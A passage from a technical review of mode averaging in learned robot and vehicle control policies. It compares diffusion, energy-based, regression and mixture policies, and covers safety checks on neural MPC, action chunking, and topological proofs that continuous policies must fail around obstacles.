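| MPC | 93.2% | 87.8% | 0.54 mm | 100% |
| Squared-error network | 10.3% | 12.9% | 13.84 mm | 80.3% |
| Diffusion model | 95.8% | 93.0% | 5.63 mm | 88.5% |

The diffusion model succeeded more often than the MPC it copied, which the team attributes to the removal of failed solutions from the training data. It also ran faster on the real robot, at 250 times a second compared with 10 for the MPC. But the MPC was about ten times as precise in simulation.

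The squared-error network did so badly partly because its training data were unusually hard: Marquez Julbe and colleagues randomised the initial guesses to obtain many different solutions. They cite earlier squared-error copies of MPC that worked well in practice. Their result shows how much conflicting labels hurt performance, but it does not rule out squared error when a designer can make the labels consistent.

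A diffusion model that draws a fresh plan at every time step can alternate between solutions. An arm that starts to go round an obstacle on the left and switches to the right a few milliseconds later will shake. Marquez Julbe and colleagues counter this by adding guidance to each denoising step, a pull towards the plan chosen at the previous time step. The pull is proportional to

(previous plan − current sample) / (1 − ᾱᵢ),

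where 1 − ᾱᵢ is the variance of the noise at step i. Guidance does for the diffusion model what warm-starting does for a solver.

In simulation, guidance cut the rate at which the controller swapped solutions from 3.00% to 0.08%, below the MPC's 0.15%. But the motion became rougher, with the median jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) rising from about 1,150 to 2,400 rad/s³. The remaining roughness came from the random noise that the sampler injects while denoising. The team stopped adding noise in the later steps, which reduced the jerk to 58 rad/s³ and the swap rate to 0.01%. Without guidance, the controllers moved too erratically to run on the real arm.

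A controller that stays close to its previous plan explores fewer alternatives. The team also tried drawing 100 plans at once and choosing among those that the model predicted to be collision-free. With this change, the share of simulated runs that went no more than 2 mm into the obstacle rose from 88.5% to 95.1%, even though guidance kept the 100 plans similar to one another.

### Checking each plan before using it

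In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) accept that their network will sometimes be wrong. It outputs a complete plan of N actions for the current state, and a separate program checks the plan before the system acts on it.

The program simulates the plan with the model of the system. The plan passes if every predicted state satisfies the constraints and the last one lies in a terminal set. This is a control invariant set around the target in which a simple, known controller keeps the system safe. For a drone, it could be a set of states close to hovering at the target.

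The program also builds a fallback plan by taking the plan it used at the previous time step, removing the action already carried out, and appending one action from the terminal controller. If the network's plan fails the check, the system follows the fallback. If both plans are safe, it follows the one with the lower objective value.

If the first plan was safe and there are no disturbances, the fallback is always safe. The previous plan kept every predicted state within the constraints and ended in the terminal set. The system is now exactly where that plan predicted, so the rest of the plan is still valid, and the terminal controller adds one more safe step at the end. The same argument applies at every later time step.

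The system also makes progress towards its target. If V(t) is the cost of the plan in use at time t and ℓ(t) is the cost of the current step, then

V(t + 1) ≤ V(t) − ℓ(t).

The fallback alone achieves this reduction, and the program replaces it only with a plan that has an even lower cost. Since V can't become negative, the step costs must shrink towards zero, which happens only as the system approaches the target. A vehicle in front of an obstacle therefore can't alternate between left and right forever. It changes sides only if the new plan is safe and has a lower cost than continuing.

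Hose and colleagues prove that the system satisfies all constraints at all times and converges to the target, however poor the network is. The proof assumes an exact model, no disturbances and a safe plan available at the start. The last assumption matters when safe plans form separate groups. If the network averages left and right at the first step, the check will reject its plan, and there will be no earlier plan to fall back on. The system can avoid this by starting from rest, where a safe plan is easy to construct, or by solving the MPC problem once in advance.

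The team tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a ten-state model of a quadrotor next to a wall. For the quadrotor, the network's plan passed the check in 72% of random test states. When the simulated drone always followed the network, it stayed safe in 84.8% of runs. With the check and the fallback, it stayed safe in every run and used the fallback in only about 8% of time steps. The network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds per step, roughly one ten-thousandth of the time the team's solver needed to converge without warm-starting.

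All the free space lies on one side of the wall, so it does not test the method on disconnected solutions. The unchecked network's failures therefore provide little evidence about mode averaging. The proof still covers an obstacle with free space on both sides, because the check examines a plan's predicted states regardless of how the network produced the plan.

Model errors are a more serious limit. If wind pushes a real drone away from its predicted position, the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. Hose and colleagues leave this mismatch to future work. They train their networks on a robust MPC with tighter constraints, but the added margin covers only the network's errors, not the model's. The check also requires known obstacle positions, which the forest drone did not have. That drone's collision estimates serve the same purpose as the check, but they come from the network and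 carry no guarantee.

### Scoring a fixed list of trajectories

Some driving systems avoid regression by choosing a trajectory from a list. In *VADv2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 4,096 trajectories from their driving data, repeatedly adding the one whose endpoint was furthest from all those already on the list. Each trajectory covers the next three seconds. The network receives camera images and gives every trajectory a probability, and the car follows the most probable one.

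For each recorded scene, training labels the listed trajectory closest to the driver's with 1 and all the others with 0, and minimises the cross-entropy

−Σₐ p_data(a) · log p(a).

The loss is lowest when p = p_data. If half the drivers in a scene pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each of these trajectories gets a probability of 0.5, and the one that runs into the obstacle gets zero. Another loss lowers the probability of trajectories that would hit other road users or cross the edge of the road. Here too, the output jumps when a different trajectory becomes the most probable.

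Jiang and colleagues compared scoring with regression by replacing only the output stage of their network. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, regression scored 89.4 out of 100 in light traffic and scoring reached 90.6. In dense traffic the results were 85.8 and 87.7. Regression trailed scoring by much less here than on the KUKA arm, probably because most traffic scenes have one obvious plan, so the few in which drivers choose different plans have little effect on the average. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines whether NAVSIM results carry over to Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which the car's actions affect what happens next. *VADv2* had the highest success rate in its own comparison on Bench2Drive, at about 50%.

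Related planners change the list of candidate trajectories or how they select from it. DiffusionDrive starts with a small set of predefined trajectories and refines them by diffusion. Jiang and colleagues criticise this approach because so few starting points may limit the result. In their comparison on NAVSIM, DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 and VADv2 scored 89.3. DriveSuprim aims to make the selection more precise.

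A list of trajectories is useful only if it contains a safe one for the current situation. One of the planners that Loquercio and colleagues tested against their drone also chose from a fixed set of manoeuvres. It never got through the narrow gap in simulation, and it failed to avoid a single pole at high speed because none of its manoeuvres was sharp enough. A list of 4,096 trajectories covers more situations. For a real car, Jiang and colleagues recommend taking several of the most probable trajectories, filtering them with fixed rules and refining the result with an optimiser.

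## Robot manipulation learned from human demonstrations

Human demonstrations are harder to standardise than a planner's, which a designer can regenerate with different settings until the examples agree. One operator moves the robot's tool round a block on the left, another on the right, and the same operator may change sides between attempts. Operators also pause, correct themselves and do the steps of a task in different orders. A robot learning manipulation tasks such as pushing, grasping or assembling objects often has only a few hundred demonstrations, which may contain several modes for the same camera image.

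Between 2021 and 2023, three teams developed policies that can represent several modes, and these outperformed most earlier methods. Later experiments cast doubt on whether this ability explains their success.

### Energies, bins and denoising

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, replaced the network that outputs an action with one that scores an action. It takes an observation o and a candidate action a and returns a number E(o, a), called the energy. The robot carries out the action with the lowest energy:

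â = argminₐ E(o, a).

Training contrasts each recorded action a with randomly drawn wrong actions ãⱼ and minimises

−ln [ exp(−E(o, a)) / (exp(−E(o, a)) + Σⱼ exp(−E(o, ãⱼ))) ].

Training lowers the energy of recorded actions and raises it elsewhere. If half the operators steer the tool left (−1) and half steer it right (+1), the energy becomes low at both actions but stays high at 0, which is a wrong action. At run time, a search procedure tries many candidate actions and narrows in on the lowest energy.

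The energy is continuous, but the chosen action jumps when one valley becomes deeper than the other. Florence and colleagues prove that a continuous energy can represent any such jump, provided that the set of correct state-action pairs includes its boundary points. They set the energy to the distance from (o, a) to the nearest correct pair. For example, suppose a vehicle should steer −1 when it is left of the centre line and +1 when it is right of it. This energy has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas a network that output the steering directly would have to be arbitrarily steep at the centre line. If the energy has small errors, the chosen action is still close to a correct one for this state or a neighbouring state. A vehicle one millimetre left of centre might steer +1 instead of −1, but it would not steer near 0. The guarantee assumes that the energy is accurate for every action and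 that the search finds the minimum.

*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui et al., 2022) introduced the Behavior Transformer (BeT). BeT first sorts the recorded actions into k groups, each with a centre, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then receives the last few observations and outputs a probability for every centre and an offset to add to it. Training raises the probability of the centre nearest to the recorded action and applies squared error only to that centre's offset, so it never fits the offset for going right to an example of going left. At run time, the policy draws a centre at random according to the probabilities and adds its offset.

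Averaging can still happen within a group. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), a later paper on the same approach, notes that k is hard to choose because too small a k puts several modes into one group and too large a k splits one mode between groups.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, used a diffusion model, like those that generate arm postures and MPC plans. Training adds noise to a recorded sequence of actions and has a network predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise, A^K, and repeats the step

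A^(k−1) = α · (A^k − γ · ε(o, A^k, k) + fresh noise),

where ε is the predicted noise, and α and γ are fixed step sizes. The starting noise largely determines which mode the sequence ends in, and the fresh noise can still move it to another mode along the way. The predicted noise approximates the slope of an energy, up to a scale factor, so training needs no random wrong actions. Chi and colleagues found this much more stable than training the energy itself. They trained with 100 denoising steps but used only 10 on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds.

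### Pushing a block round either side

Chi and colleagues illustrated the problem with the Push-T task, in which a robot uses a round tool to push a T-shaped block onto a target. When the tool is on the wrong side of the block, it has to go round, and left and right are equally good. From one such state, their policy went left about as often as right and stayed on the side it started towards. The energy-based policy and a recurrent network with a mixture output like Bishop's both favoured one side. BeT switched between sides because it sampled each action separately.

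In simulation, the score for Push-T is the share of the target that the block covers. The best diffusion policies reached 0.95, the energy-based policy 0.90, BeT 0.79 and the mixture network 0.67. The energy-based policy did well despite favouring one side, so a policy can succeed without using both modes. On a real robot, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of trials, the mixture network in 20% and the energy-based policy in none. Many failures occurred between stages of the task, where the mixture network often got stuck near the block. Chi and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the multiple modes at these points and partly to pauses in the recordings, which the other policies had learned to copy.

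This comparison did not include plain regression, meaning a network trained with squared error to output one action. The two earlier teams did include it, in other pushing tasks and in driving:

| Task | Regression | Energy model or BeT |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot: push two blocks in a fixed order (Florence and colleagues) | 35.0% | 85.0% |
| Real robot: push two blocks in either order (Florence and colleagues) | 55.0% | 88.3% |
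| Real robot: insert a block with 1 mm of clearance (Florence and colleagues) | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Simulation: push two blocks in either order (Shafiullah and colleagues) | 0% | 71% |
| Simulation: drive round a building (Shafiullah and colleagues) | 98% | 98% |

On the real robot, the gap between the two policies was largest on the precise insertion task. The task designed to have several modes, pushing the blocks in either order, had the smallest gap in percentage points, apart from a sorting task that neither policy did well. These results are therefore weaker evidence that robots need to represent several modes than they seemed at the time.

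The type of network also matters. Shafiullah and colleagues used a simple feedforward network for regression and a transformer for BeT. On block pushing, BeT retained 25% of its performance when they removed the groups but kept the transformer, and none when they kept the groups but replaced the transformer with a feedforward network. In simulation, the diffusion policies of Chi and colleagues got both blocks into their targets 94% of the time with a transformer and 11% with a convolutional network.

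In the driving task, half the recordings went round the building on the left and half on the right. Regression went right in every successful run, rather than averaging the two routes and crashing. This may be because a small drift to the right took the car to positions from which all the recordings turned right. Regression did average in the same team's simplest test, in which a point had to get past a block in the middle of its path. Where the recordings split left and right, regression output an action of about zero.

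### Do the modes explain the success?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared regression with generative policies on 28 standard tasks. The generative policies used flow matching, which turns noise into actions over several steps, as in the arm case. The regression policies used the same networks with the noise and step inputs set to zero. The generative policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. On Push-T, regression performed about as well.

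The team then ran three tests of whether several modes explain the remaining gap. First, they sampled many actions from the generative policy in states that should offer several options, and the actions formed a single cluster. In Push-T, every sampled path went round the same side of the block, even from a position on the block's axis of symmetry.

Second, they replaced the random action with the mean of 64 samples. If the samples had come from separate modes, their mean would often have been a bad action. But success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, which involves a precise insertion.

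Third, they removed the human variation from the Tool-Hang data. They ran a trained generative policy with its noise set to zero, recorded its actions, and trained new policies on the recordings. The new generative policy still did better than regression, scoring 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the original data.

The first two tests show which modes the trained policies use, which may be fewer than the recordings contain. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies increasingly settle on one or a few modes as training progresses. In two tasks with four modes, the policies never used one of the four. This may be why Chi and colleagues saw both sides of the T and Pan and colleagues saw only one. The third test is not entirely one-sided, because the gap shrank by 12 percentage points, from 20 to 8. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden modes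 may remain in the human data, and claim only that these modes cannot explain the whole gap. A robot's recordings are probably also more regular than a person's in other ways, so the 12-point drop does not measure the effect of modes alone.

They attribute the missing modes to sparse recordings. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so in a few hundred recordings, two operators seldom act differently in nearly identical situations. The network can then fit both operators by changing its action sharply between their situations. When the team constructed data with two actions in the same state, regression did output the midpoint between them, while the generative policy learned both.

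Generative policies were no better than regression policies at making steep changes in action. On Push-T, the team found that the regression policy's action changed about twice as fast with the observation as the generative policy's (0.90 compared with 0.45).

### A policy with two steps

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a minimal iterative policy (MIP) that makes a first guess and corrects it once. One network π does both steps, and training minimises

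|π(o, 0, 0) − a|² + |π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a|²,

where a is the recorded action and z is random noise. The first term is ordinary regression. The second teaches the network to recover the action from a slightly noisy version of it. At run time, the policy computes a first guess a₀ = π(o, 0, 0) and carries out π(o, 0.9a₀, 0.9), with no randomness.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a benchmark with many household tasks, after the team fine-tuned the same large pretrained model with each method.

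| Group of tasks | Regression (squared error) | Flow matching | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 92.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Goal | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Spatial | 97.2% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Long tasks | 78.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

MIP matched flow matching with two network evaluations instead of nine or ten. Adding noise during training without the second step did no better than regression, and taking the second step without noise did worse. The team found that MIP and flow matching kept their actions closer to the expert's when the robot had strayed from the recorded situations, but could not explain why. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on further training of generative policies, also describes MIP as the simplest policy that retains the performance of flow-based ones.

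MIP does not reliably solve mode averaging. Suppose 60% of the recordings in one state have the action +1 and 40% have −1. The ideal first guess is the mean, 0.2, so the second step receives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In training, that step's inputs were scattered around +0.9 and −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of 0.18 is far more likely to have come from the +0.9 group, so the ideal correction is almost exactly +1. However, 0.18 is more than seven standard deviations from that group's centre, so the actual network has had almost no training on such inputs. With a 50:50 split, the ideal first guess is 0, and even the ideal correction leaves it at 0.

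### Replies from 2026

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the recorded demonstrations for several modes. They found few in standard simulation benchmarks and confirmed that regression is competitive there. They also built navigation tasks and a physical robot task, both with several modes, to study how generative policies lose modes.

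Datres and colleagues analyze policies that receive a random code z in addition to the state. During training, an encoder computes the code using the recorded action, and a penalty with weight β keeps these codes close to the distribution from which the robot will later draw them. To reproduce K equally common modes without error, the code must carry at least ln K nats of information about the action, which for two modes is 0.69 nats, or one bit. They show that the penalty limits this information to C/β, where C does not depend on β. If β is too large, the code carries too little information to determine which side to take, and a policy trained with squared error again averages the two sides.

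Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, argue that a robot needs several modes only in some phases of a task, such as at a junction. Their policy starts the flow from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent actions,

a₀ = (1 − w) · recent actions + w · noise,

and a small network chooses w between 0 and 1 for each situation. Training penalises starting points that vary less than the next actions in recordings with similar histories. On four real tasks, the average success rate was 16.67% higher than with ordinary flow matching, and computing an action took 83.20% less time. Jia and colleagues also observed that deterministic policies sometimes hit obstacles in a navigation task because they averaged modes.

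These replies largely support Pan and colleagues on the usual benchmarks. They also suggest that an average over whole tasks can hide the problem because a policy may need to choose between modes for only a second or two.

### When the average is unsafe

A robot that pushes a block can usually recover from a bad action, unlike a car that hits an obstacle. The simulated Push-T score is the highest coverage reached at any point in the attempt, so a tool that bumps into the T and then goes around it can still get a full score. Similar success rates on Push-T are therefore weak evidence that two policies aim between valid routes equally often.

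When recordings are sparse, a policy also interpolates between them instead of averaging them. A steep policy switches sides within an unsafe band that may be too narrow to affect a benchmark. An evaluation like that of Chi and colleagues, with 50 starts for each of three trained networks, has a 47% chance of missing a band that contains 0.5% of the starts. If the policy succeeds only 80% or 90% of the time, a failure caused by the band can also go unnoticed among failures of other kinds.

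The sparsity is also specific to the data. When a vehicle controller receives only a position, a heading and a speed, and engineers collect millions of examples for it, conflicting actions in nearly the same state are common. The KUKA arm trained on millions of MPC plans was in this situation, and regression did far worse than diffusion there.

Designers who can control the demonstrations may do better to remove a mode than to represent it. Datres and colleagues point out that the robot then loses alternatives it may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the usual solution. But using more modes can lower the success rate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* restored the neglected modes and had a 93.33% success rate on the Place Shoe task, compared with 100% for the ordinary policy. The paper attributes such losses mainly to the restored modes, which the robot carried out less reliably.

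### Samples between two modes

A generative policy that does learn both modes can still produce actions between them. Take a policy that turns one normally distributed random number u into an action through a continuous function G with a Lipschitz constant of 10. The left and right modes are equally likely and lie a distance of 1 apart. As u increases from a value that gives a left action to one that gives a right action, the action has to cross the gap, and this takes a stretch of u at least 1/10 = 0.1 long. With equal modes and a single crossing, the shortest stretch runs from −0.05 to 0.05. The probability of drawing u from it is

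2Φ(0.05) − 1 ≈ 0.040,

so at least 4% of the actions fall between the modes. More crossings or more random numbers cannot reduce this share, by the same argument about flat boundaries that Tanielian and colleagues used for image generators.

The share depends on the balance between the modes. If 90% of the actions go right, the crossing moves to a less likely part of the bell curve and the minimum share falls to about 1.8%. If the modes are equally likely, a share below 0.1% requires a Lipschitz constant of about 400. Setting the noise to zero, as Pan and colleagues did in some tests, makes the policy deterministic but does not help here, because u = 0 lies in the middle of the crossing.

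Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general version for push-forward models, which transform Gaussian noise with a deterministic network. The difference between the generated distribution and the real one has a lower bound that depends on the separation of the modes and the network's Lipschitz constant. Designers often limit this constant to keep training stable, which conflicts with fitting well-separated modes. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* lists several ways to limit it, such as clipping the network's parameters or penalising steep gradients.

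In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models did not have this limitation. One likely reason is that they apply a network many times, and the Lipschitz constants of successive steps can multiply. Ten steps with a constant of 2 each can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which lowers the minimum share that falls between two equal modes from 4% to 0.04%.

But a trained model may not reach a low minimum even when one exists. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports that diffusion models frequently generate samples between nearby modes, where there are no training data. One of its experiments, on a simple one-dimensional distribution, used 100 million generated samples to make the interpolated ones visible.

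The mathematics of denoising shows where such samples can come from. Suppose the modes are at −m and +m and the denoiser receives x, an action plus noise of standard deviation σ. Its best estimate of the action is

m · tanh(mx/σ²).

The slope of this function at the midpoint, x = 0, is m²/σ². For m = 0.5, the slope is 25 when σ = 0.1 and 2,500 when σ = 0.01. A network that cannot learn a slope this steep pulls samples near the midpoint too weakly towards either mode, and some of them stay there.

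The 4% limit assumes that the noise forms a single connected cloud. BeT avoids the limit by drawing a group at random, which makes its action jump. *MOSS* (2026) divides the source noise of a flow policy into components, assigns them to modes of behaviour, and moves them further apart where the modes matter. If two equal components of standard deviation 1 are centred at −3 and +3, the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 has a probability of about 0.04%, even with a Lipschitz constant of 10. The division also lets the designer choose the mode. A designer who can check actions against a map or a model can also reject the remaining bad samples, as Zhang and colleagues did for arm postures.

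### Changing sides between plans

A policy that samples a good action every time can still fail by switching sides from one step to the next, as the diffusion-based copy of MPC did without guidance. Chi and colleagues reduced this problem by having the policy output a sequence of actions (a chunk) and carry out part of it before planning again. Carrying out eight steps worked best for most of their tasks. Fewer steps made the motion less consistent, and many more made the robot react too slowly. Their real robot ran at 10 commands per second, so eight steps took 0.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time.

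Mode averaging can return at run time, where one chunk ends and the next begins, even when the policy represents both modes perfectly. Temporal ensembling, a common way to smooth this transition, averages the overlapping parts of successive chunks. If the old chunk passes 5 cm to the left of an obstacle's centre and the new one 5 cm to the right, their equal-weighted average goes through the centre. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes an alternative called Bidirectional Decoding, which samples several chunks and selects one, so it does not mix the two sides.

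*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black et al., 2025) introduces Real-Time Chunking, which also accounts for the time the policy needs to compute. The method treats generating the next chunk as an inpainting problem, like filling in the missing part of a picture. Suppose a chunk has H = 16 actions, the robot starts computing a new one every s = 8 steps, and the computation takes d = 4 steps. When the computation starts, eight actions of the old chunk remain. The robot will carry out four of them before the new chunk is ready, so the new chunk has to match those four. The other four guide the new chunk with decreasing strength, which is called soft masking. The old chunk doesn't constrain the last eight actions of the new one, so they can be based on new observations. The method requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d. If s were larger than H − d, the old chunk would run out before the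 new one was ready.

This differs from temporal ensembling because the old actions influence the new chunk while the policy is still generating it. If the old chunk has begun to go left, the policy is guided towards a complete sequence that starts this way, and most such sequences continue left. The guidance in diffusion-based approximate MPC works on the same principle, and both methods introduce hysteresis. But the guidance doesn't guarantee that the new chunk will agree with the old one. If the policy has learned the modes poorly, or a new observation strongly favours the other side, the result can still lie between the two modes.

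The guidance also takes time to compute, and this delay can reduce performance, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*. The paper's method adapts the policy during training, adds no computation at run time, and outperformed the existing methods in the paper's tests. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) also addresses continuity between chunks and uses the same division into a fully guided part, a part with decreasing guidance, and the part the robot carries out.

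Stronger continuity between chunks makes it harder for the robot to change sides when it should. If a person steps into the path on the left after the robot has started to go left, favouring agreement with the old chunk biases the new one towards the person. The four fixed actions in the example above last 0.4 seconds at 10 commands per second, and the robot cannot change them in response to new observations unless a separate safety system intervenes.

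## A vehicle that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right

The driving policies of Zou and colleagues interpolated between steering left and steering right even though there were no demonstrations to average. Zou and colleagues use the term policy bifurcation for the abrupt change of action that a safe policy may need, such as the jump from steering left to steering right at the centre line. They prove when a continuous policy must fail, regardless of the training algorithm.

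### Following a loop of starts

In the proof, the vehicle has a state x that changes at the rate f(x, u), where u = π(x) is the policy's action. A policy is feasible if, from every starting state in a given set, the vehicle never enters the obstacle and is in the goal region at a fixed time T.

Zou and colleagues call a set of states contractible if every loop in it can shrink gradually to a point without crossing the obstacle. A row of starting states in front of the obstacle is contractible, because a loop there can only run along the row and back. A ring of starting states around the obstacle is not contractible, because a loop around the ring can't shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. Farber used the usual, stronger definition from topology, which requires the whole set to shrink to a point.

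We can imagine a vehicle at every point of a loop of starting states, with the vehicles able to pass through one another. They all set off at the same moment and follow the same feasible continuous policy. If f and π have finite Lipschitz constants, neighbouring vehicles stay close together, so the vehicles always form an unbroken loop. This loop never crosses the obstacle, because no vehicle does. At time T it lies entirely in the goal region. If that region is contractible, like a patch of open road, the loop can then shrink to a point within it. The drive followed by the shrinking continuously contracts the original loop to a point without touching the obstacle.

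The same reasoning works for loops that combine states from different times. Zou and colleagues add time to the state and collect every pair of state and time that the vehicles reach. If the vehicles at all points of a loop in this set drive on until time T, their final states again form a loop in the goal region. Zou and colleagues therefore conclude in a lemma that, when the goal region is contractible, the set of states and times reached by a feasible continuous policy is also contractible.

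### No safe policy, or only a worse one

No continuous policy is feasible if the starting positions include a ring around the obstacle and the goal region lies to one side of it. Such a policy would allow the ring to shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

The contradiction comes from the number of times a loop goes round the obstacle, which on a flat floor is always a whole number. The ring of starting positions goes round it once, and a loop inside the goal region goes round it zero times. A whole number cannot change gradually from one to zero, so at least one vehicle must hit the obstacle or miss the goal.

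In three dimensions, a loop of drones around a floating ball can slip off over the top, so this theorem does not apply even when the starting positions surround the ball completely. The argument still works if a sphere of drones replaces the loop, because a sphere around the ball cannot shrink to a point without crossing it.

The other theorem covers starting points that don't surround the obstacle. Suppose that, to earn the most reward, a vehicle starting at a has to pass on the left and one starting at b on the right. We can form a loop by following the route from a to the goal region, moving within that region to the end of b's route, following b's route in reverse, and returning from b to a through the starting points. This loop goes round the obstacle, so it can't shrink to a point without crossing it, and by the lemma no feasible continuous policy can produce both routes. A feasible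 continuous policy may still exist, but it has to send both vehicles round the same side and so earns less reward.

The loop can be constructed only if a continuous path of permitted starting positions connects a and b. If the vehicle can start only from two separate parking bays, with a in one and b in the other, no such path exists, so a continuous policy can pass left from one bay and right from the other.

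### Which theorem covers the driving task

In the main simulation, called Bypass, the vehicle follows a straight reference path, goes round a stationary obstacle on it and then returns to the path. The starts that Zou and colleagues plot lie side by side before the obstacle and do not form a loop around it, so their proof that no feasible continuous policy exists does not apply here. If there is enough room, a policy that always passes on the left is both continuous and safe, and its only drawback is lower reward. Zou and colleagues write that a continuous policy inevitably violates the constraints in this task, but they prove this only for continuous policies that use both sides.

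The amount of room can change the answer. Take a car that travels at 20 m/s and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Suppose its centre has to be at least 1.9 m to the left or right of the obstacle's centre to get past. Moving sideways by s metres takes √(2s/4) seconds, during which the car covers the following distances:

| Start | To pass on the left | To pass on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m left of centre | 13.4 m | 24.1 m |
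| Centre | 19.5 m | 19.5 m |
| 1 m right of centre | 24.1 m | 13.4 m |

If the obstacle is 30 m ahead, always passing on the left is safe from all these starts. If it is 21 m ahead, every start still has a safe side, but neither side is safe for all of them. If the car also cannot brake, then under a continuous policy its sideways position when it reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its start, from clear on the left to clear on the right, so some starts in between must end in a collision. No continuous policy is safe in this case, even though the starts form a simple row, which shows that the conditions in the theorems are sufficient for failure but not necessary.

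### A policy that can jump

Zou and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm called multimodal policy optimization (MUPO). Like Bishop's network for the robot arm, its policy network outputs a mixture of bell curves, here two. The vehicle carries out the mean of the curve with the larger weight, so its action can jump when the other curve's weight becomes larger.

A single mean could imitate a jump by changing steeply near the centre line, which would bring back a narrow band of unsafe steering angles. MUPO prevents such a steep change with spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's layers to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit, 1.0 in these experiments. If this meant one radian per metre, a single mean would need 0.4 m of road to change from 0.2 radians left to 0.2 radians right. The policy does much better if each curve covers only one side.

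Training also has to find both sides. The algorithm learns an estimate Q(x, u) of the total future reward after action u, with a large penalty C for each violation of the constraints. It then adjusts the policy towards a target distribution in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(Q(x, u)/α),

where α controls how much the target favours the best actions. In front of an obstacle, this target has one peak for steering left and another for steering right.

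The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and its value depends on their order. The reverse KL divergence averages ln(policy/target) over the policy's actions, while the forward KL divergence averages ln(target/policy) over the target's actions. Suppose the target has equal peaks at −0.2 and +0.2 radians, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy matches only one of them. The reverse divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the policy's actions are all likely under the target. The forward divergence is about 15.3, because half of the target's actions are almost impossible under the policy. Training with the forward divergence penalises a policy much more strongly for missing a peak.

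The forward divergence has a practical drawback, because it requires samples from the target distribution. MUPO draws them approximately with Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an action towards higher Q and adds random noise. According to Zou and colleagues, policies that rely on the forward divergence may not perform well, since accurate sampling is difficult. They therefore minimise

reverse KL + λ · forward KL

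and reduce λ from 1.0 to 0 during training. The forward term helps the policy find both modes early on, and the reverse term refines its actions later.

Two bell curves can represent a choice between passing on the left and on the right, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of bell curves cannot approximate every distribution. They consider diffusion models more flexible but too slow at finding the most probable action.

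A policy that can jump between turning left and turning right is safe only if the left-turning mean is safe in every state where its weight is larger, right up to the switching line, and the same holds for the right-turning mean. MUPO's penalty encourages this but does not guarantee it, even without noise in the position measurements near the line.

### Simulations and a real robot

Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with two standard algorithms that train continuous policies, soft actor-critic (SAC) and its distributional version, DSAC. MUPO uses DSAC's method of estimating the distribution of future rewards, because the rewards vary widely when a policy has several modes. In the usual evaluation from random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, both higher than SAC's, and seemed to satisfy the constraints.

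The MUPO and DSAC policies had looked equally safe in the random evaluation. The team then placed the Bypass vehicle at −0.01, 0 and +0.01 m from the centre. With MUPO, the steering changed abruptly between these starts and the vehicle got past the obstacle, whereas with DSAC it changed smoothly and the vehicle violated the constraints.

In the other simulation, Encounter, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the controlled vehicle can accelerate to pass first or slow down to let it pass. All the policies accelerated when the controlled vehicle started further ahead and braked when it started further back. From starting positions in between, SAC and DSAC chose intermediate accelerations, while MUPO switched from one manoeuvre to the other. As in Bypass, a continuous policy could avoid the switch, here by always yielding, if the vehicle can slow down in time from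 every starting position.

The team also tested a Geekplus M200 mobile robot, which followed a straight line at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. Under MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from all the starting positions shown. The failure therefore occurs on real hardware, but there were too few runs to estimate how often.

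### The dog, the cat and the shopping cart

Zou and colleagues say they were the first to identify the mechanism of policy bifurcation. That may be true within reinforcement learning, but control theorists knew the underlying argument long before. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* illustrated it in 1999 with a dog that has to reach a motionless cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. Because the dog chooses its direction from its current position alone, its choice between left and right must be discontinuous at some position.

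Sontag bases this on a theorem by Milnor about domains of attraction, the sets of starts from which a system settles at a stable point. If the system's motion is smooth, its domain of attraction has the same shape as ordinary space, which has no holes. The reason resembles Zou and colleagues' lemma. Every loop of starts eventually moves into a small disc around the stable point, where it can shrink to a point. A plane with a rectangle cut out has a hole, so no smooth policy can lead the dog to the cat from every start. Zou and colleagues consider a specified set of starts instead, add a deadline and examine what is lost by using only one side.

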